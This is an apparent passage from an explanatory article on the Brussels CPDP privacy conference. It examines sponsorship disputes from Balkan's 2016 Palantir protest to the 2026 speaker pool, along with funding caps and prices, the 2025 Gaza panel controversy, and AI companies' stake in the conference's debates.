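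Officials have also released information at the conference. At a 2026 panel of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the Commission announced that researchers had made 49 requests for non-public platform data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that none had yet been approved.

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the most promising case of a change to a legal text. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Alessandro Mantelero led a call by academics to include one in the AI Act, and the final Act contains it. They received an award for the call at CPDP's opening night in 2024. But the award came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), and Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP sat on CPDP's scientific committee. Malgieri also represented the Brussels Privacy Hub, which co-organised the evening. People close to the conference therefore campaigned for the clause, but the award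 is not evidence that the clause was connected to a CPDP panel or that the academics' call persuaded the legislators.

The definition of personal data is an even weaker case. The Council rejected the change that speakers attacked at CPDP in May 2026, but member states had opposed it since February. White links the member states' thinking to a joint opinion by the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

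No known official document credits a CPDP panel or chapter with a change to EU law on AI. In July, CPDP (2026) published rapporteurs' reports on selected sessions, which it describes as the rapporteurs' own interpretation. Such reports can record what a speaker argued, but showing that an official changed a draft because of it would take evidence from inside the institutions.

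## Disputes over sponsors and speakers, 2016 to 2025

In late 2015, CPDP invited Aral Balkan, a designer and privacy campaigner, to speak about surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. His fellow panellists would have included Marc Rotenberg, European Parliament president Martin Schulz, and Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, who popularised the term. Balkan was delighted until he looked at the conference website and saw that its sponsors included Palantir, an American company that develops data analysis software for armies, police forces and border agencies.

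Balkan withdrew and published his reasons in *Why I'm not speaking at CPDP*. The post is undated but almost certainly concerns the 2016 edition, which EFF, an American digital rights group, listed for 26 to 29 January. Balkan refers back to Amsterdam Privacy Week, whose sponsors he had attacked in October 2015, as the technology news site Motherboard (2015) reported. Caspar Bowden had died in 2015, and Balkan also objects to CPDP honouring him in front of Palantir's logo.

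### Balkan's case against the sponsors

Balkan did not mind Google or Facebook sponsoring a general technology conference, because nobody disputes that they are leading technology companies. He argued that by sponsoring a privacy conference, they buy a reputation they lack for being on the right side of the issue. He compared this to Philip Morris sponsoring a lung cancer conference. His objection would hold even if no sponsor ever influenced a session. He was willing to debate the companies on a panel, but wrote that as sponsors, "they've paid for the table".

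However, he doubted that sponsors had no influence. Microsoft employees were chairing two sessions, one of which had a Facebook employee among its speakers. A Facebook employee was chairing a third, where the consultancy Ctrl-Shift would present a project that Facebook had commissioned. Sponsors therefore had prominent places on the programme, but the invitation to Balkan and Zuboff suggests that they did not keep their critics off it.

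Balkan's fellow panellists encouraged him to take part "under protest", and he considered it until De Hert replied to his complaint. Balkan called the reply "cavalier". He would not quote it because the emails were private, but he summarised De Hert as saying that CPDP welcomed sponsors without much caring who they were, and saw itself as neutral ground where all parties could talk. This is Balkan's side of the exchange, and he wrote it in anger. De Hert may have said that he would take anyone's money, or Balkan may have inferred it from a more general defence of open debate.

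Balkan asked whether there was any company CPDP would refuse. He would have excluded any company whose core business was making money from personal data or that benefited from the erosion of privacy. That clearly covered Google and Facebook, which earned most of their income from targeted advertising. It fit Microsoft less well, since most of its income came from software and services, but Balkan refused to appear in front of its banner too.

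Balkan also rejected the argument that CPDP could not survive without such sponsors. He had organised three conferences, including a privacy summit with no sponsors, and said that being selective made fundraising harder but not impossible. But CPDP was a large event by then. CPDP says its sponsorship also helps doctoral students and activists to attend, so some people who share Balkan's views might lose their places without it. Neither side offered evidence on the central question of whether a logo at CPDP makes regulators or the public think better of a company.

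### The end of Palantir's sponsorship

CPDP later dropped Palantir as a sponsor. The evidence comes from a dispute over another event, the Amsterdam Privacy Conference (APC), which had made the company a platinum sponsor for 2018. Two research groups, DATACTIVE in Amsterdam and the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff, withdrew in protest that September. They objected above all to Palantir's work for the American immigration agency ICE, which they said had helped the agency find and deport undocumented immigrants. DATACTIVE's *Why we won’t be at APC 2018* (2018) noted that CPDP had "recently stopped accepting sponsorship from Palantir", but gave no date or reason.

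Some of the same researchers drafted a wider protest, Funding Matters (2018), which called for rigorous criteria for corporate sponsorship, based for example on human rights impact assessments. Balkan signed it, as did several people close to CPDP, including van Brakel, a co-founder of Privacy Salon, and Irina Baraliuc, who gave Privacy Salon as her affiliation. Eleni Kosta, Claudia Diaz, Kristina Irion and Jo Pierson, who were all on CPDP's scientific board in 2026, also signed. By 2018, opposition to Palantir had spread to people close to the conference, which may be why CPDP gave up the money.

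### The rules and the prices

CPDP's funding policy now addresses Balkan's question about limits on sponsorship. It allows, but does not require, the organisers to decline a sponsor whose main activities are incompatible with the spirit and aims of the conference, or whose presence makes other participants unwilling to take part. Balkan's withdrawal could have counted against Palantir on the second ground.

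The policy also limits each sponsor to 7.5 per cent of the conference's total cost, and private companies together to 49 per cent. CPDP labels each panel with its organiser's name and has promised since 2016 to disclose which speakers are backed by a sponsor. The programming committee checks sponsors' panels for balance and can add a speaker. It is accountable for individual sponsors to the scientific committee, on which De Hert also sits.

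The policy gives €36,000 as the price of the largest sponsorship package, but CPDP charged more than that for the 2026 edition. These packages included a part in the programme:

| Package | Price before VAT | Part in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Main stage panel | €40,000 | Organise a panel on the main stage |
| Extended visibility | €30,000 | Organise a panel |
| Lounge platform | €12,000, or €5,000 for smaller firms | Hold closed-door discussions |
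| Culture Club | €9,000 | Possibly chair, introduce or moderate in the arts programme |
| Enhanced visibility | €8,000, or €6,000 for smaller firms | Host a workshop or support an academic session |

A €40,000 sponsorship stays within the 7.5 per cent limit only if the whole conference costs at least about €533,000. If the sponsor also paid €11,000 to host a cocktail reception, the conference would have to cost at least €680,000. Neither the policy nor the price list gives the conference's total cost, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether CPDP keeps to the limit.

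At a total cost of €533,000, the 49 per cent rule would allow about €261,000 from companies. That would cover main-stage panels for six companies and leave about €21,000 for smaller packages. The two limits therefore do much more to prevent dependence on any one company than on companies as a group. In CPDP's magazine, *Shared Futures Competing Visions* (2026), the organisers present the 49 per cent limit as a benefit to commercial sponsors because it helps them "maintain an exclusive position" in the field.

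Universities, public bodies and civil society groups pay far less. In 2025 their fee was €1,500 a panel, including entry for the moderator and four speakers, according to CPDP's *Call for Panels Submission*. Even if CPDP had charged this for all of its roughly 90 panels, it would have earned about €135,000, around a quarter of €533,000. The call also directed think tanks with links to industry towards sponsorship, which makes it harder for a company to get a cheap panel through one of them.

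Under the policy, sponsorship gives no institution influence over "the entire programme", but a company that pays €30,000 has a great deal of influence over one panel, including its topic and most of its speakers, subject to the committee's checks.

### The speaker pool

For the 2026 edition, CPDP tried a different way of bringing companies onto panels, creating a pool of experts from sponsoring organisations from which other organisers could choose. In its *Panel Submission Form*, CPDP told applicants that one of their four speakers "may be selected" from the pool, and that this would help them meet the requirement for a mix of sectors.

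Suppose a university wanted to hold a panel on the AI Act with two academics, a regulator and someone from industry. It could take the industry speaker from the pool instead of finding one itself, but a sponsor's employee would then be on a panel listed in the programme under the university's name. An AI developer that had not sponsored the conference would have nobody in the pool, however much its engineers knew about the subject.

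De Hert responded to criticism of the pool in a signed statement, which CPDP (2025) published on 23 December. He said that some organisers liked the pool, while others feared that it would affect how independent the conference appeared or leave the sponsors' role unclear. His summary is the only known account of these objections, and he named no critics and gave no numbers. He called scrutiny of sponsorship "both legitimate and necessary".

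De Hert described CPDP as a conference for everyone with a stake in the field, with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as a shared reference point, and not as "a trade fair or an activist forum". This is close to the neutral position Balkan had attributed to him almost ten years earlier, but the statement acknowledged limits that Balkan thought De Hert lacked. De Hert wrote that CPDP had ended relationships with sponsors when "reference groups" raised concerns. He named no sponsor, but Palantir would fit this description.

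He announced that CPDP had changed its website to make clear that organisers did not have to use the pool "where this is not appropriate for the panel". This was a small concession, because the submission form already used the word "may" on 12 December and the new wording could still imply that organisers should use the pool when appropriate.

De Hert also wrote that the pool was "replacing the previous sponsorship-based panel organisation system". Yet the 2026 price list offers sponsors panels of their own for €30,000 and €40,000. CPDP may have reintroduced these packages after the criticism or never withdrawn them. Under its *Call for Workshops* (2025), commercial organisations still had to be sponsors to run a workshop, while non-profit groups could apply independently.

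The pool's effects are difficult to trace. CPDP's published programme for 2026, for example, lists Ben Brake of DOT Europe, a trade association for internet companies, on a Brussels Privacy Hub panel about age limits online. The entry gives his employer and the organiser, but not whether he came from the pool or the organiser invited him independently.

### The Gaza panels

The organisers had already faced an accusation of interference that year, about their own decisions rather than their sponsors. The 2025 programme included two panels on technology and the war in Gaza. One, organised by the digital rights group Access Now, was about the role of technology companies and the EU in "facilitating war crimes and genocide". The other covered surveillance and "data violence" in Palestine.

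On 22 May, the second day of the conference, Access Now (2025) published a statement condemning CPDP's handling of the panels. Amnesty International, the research centre SOMO, the Equinox Racial Justice Initiative, the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh and members of both panels also signed. They said that, after publishing the preliminary programme, CPDP had advised the organisers to remove the word "genocide" and references to crimes and violations of international law.

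According to the signatories, CPDP then added a disclaimer to these two panels alone, attributing the text to the panel organiser and noting that the International Court of Justice had yet to decide the case about Israel's conduct in Gaza. CPDP removed the disclaimer when the panels' organisers asked. The signatories argued that people do not need a court ruling to discuss genocide, because international law exists to prevent it. CPDP already labelled every panel with its organiser's name, so the subject was the only reason for a special notice, though there was a case for telling readers that the legal question was still open.

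CPDP (2025) replied the same day. It regretted that parts of its communication had not been acceptable to the organisers, denied intending to silence or censor anyone, and promised to discuss the matter with its scientific committee. It did not dispute the specific claims, so the signatories' account of the advice and the disclaimer is probably accurate.

Access Now's panel kept its wording. CPDP's programme entry, *Technologies at war*, still has "war crimes and genocide" in the title and no disclaimer, and lists the session in the Grande Halle on 23 May. CPDP tried to change how the organisers described their subject but did not stop them from presenting it in their own terms. Its "advice" was still a form of pressure, because CPDP can decline panels.

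The signatories did not accuse any sponsor of intervening, and the episode is not evidence that sponsors had influence. Some large technology companies might well have found Access Now's panel unwelcome, though, because it was about how companies contributed to the war through cloud computing, content moderation and hardware.

By the 2026 edition, CPDP had set up the Oversight Committee, which can also consider speakers, partners and sponsors "with political dimensions" if the scientific committee refers them. According to CPDP's *What is the Oversight Committee?*, the executive director appoints the committee's three members for two years. The first three were Rotenberg, who also sits on the scientific board, the lawyer Thibaut D'hulst, and Christel Simons of Privacy Salon. The committee announces that it has discussed a subject but keeps the content of its decision confidential. If the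 committee had existed in 2025, Access Now could have complained to it, but it would not have told other participants what it recommended.

### Sponsors with a stake in AI rules

Google, TikTok, Apple and the EDPS were among the sponsors in 2026, according to Digital Watch. Google had a photo booth where participants could alter their pictures with one of its AI models. Google has a direct interest in the conference's debates because the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and the Digital Omnibus could make it easier to train such models on personal data.

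Under the price list, such a company can buy a panel on these rules, and the pool gives it another way to be heard. Small AI developers are less likely to have €30,000 to spend, so conference attendees may hear the industry's case mainly from its largest companies. A company with a large legal department can handle paperwork that would seriously burden a start-up, so the interests of large and small developers can differ.

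There is no comparable evidence that sponsors have softened the conference's treatment of AI rules. TACD's visitor complained that the panels against the Omnibus were like-minded, and a company hoping for looser rules would have had little reason to pay for them. If De Hert is right that European companies prefer private political channels, a panel at CPDP is a minor part of their lobbying, and the sponsorship matters more to the conference than to the sponsors.
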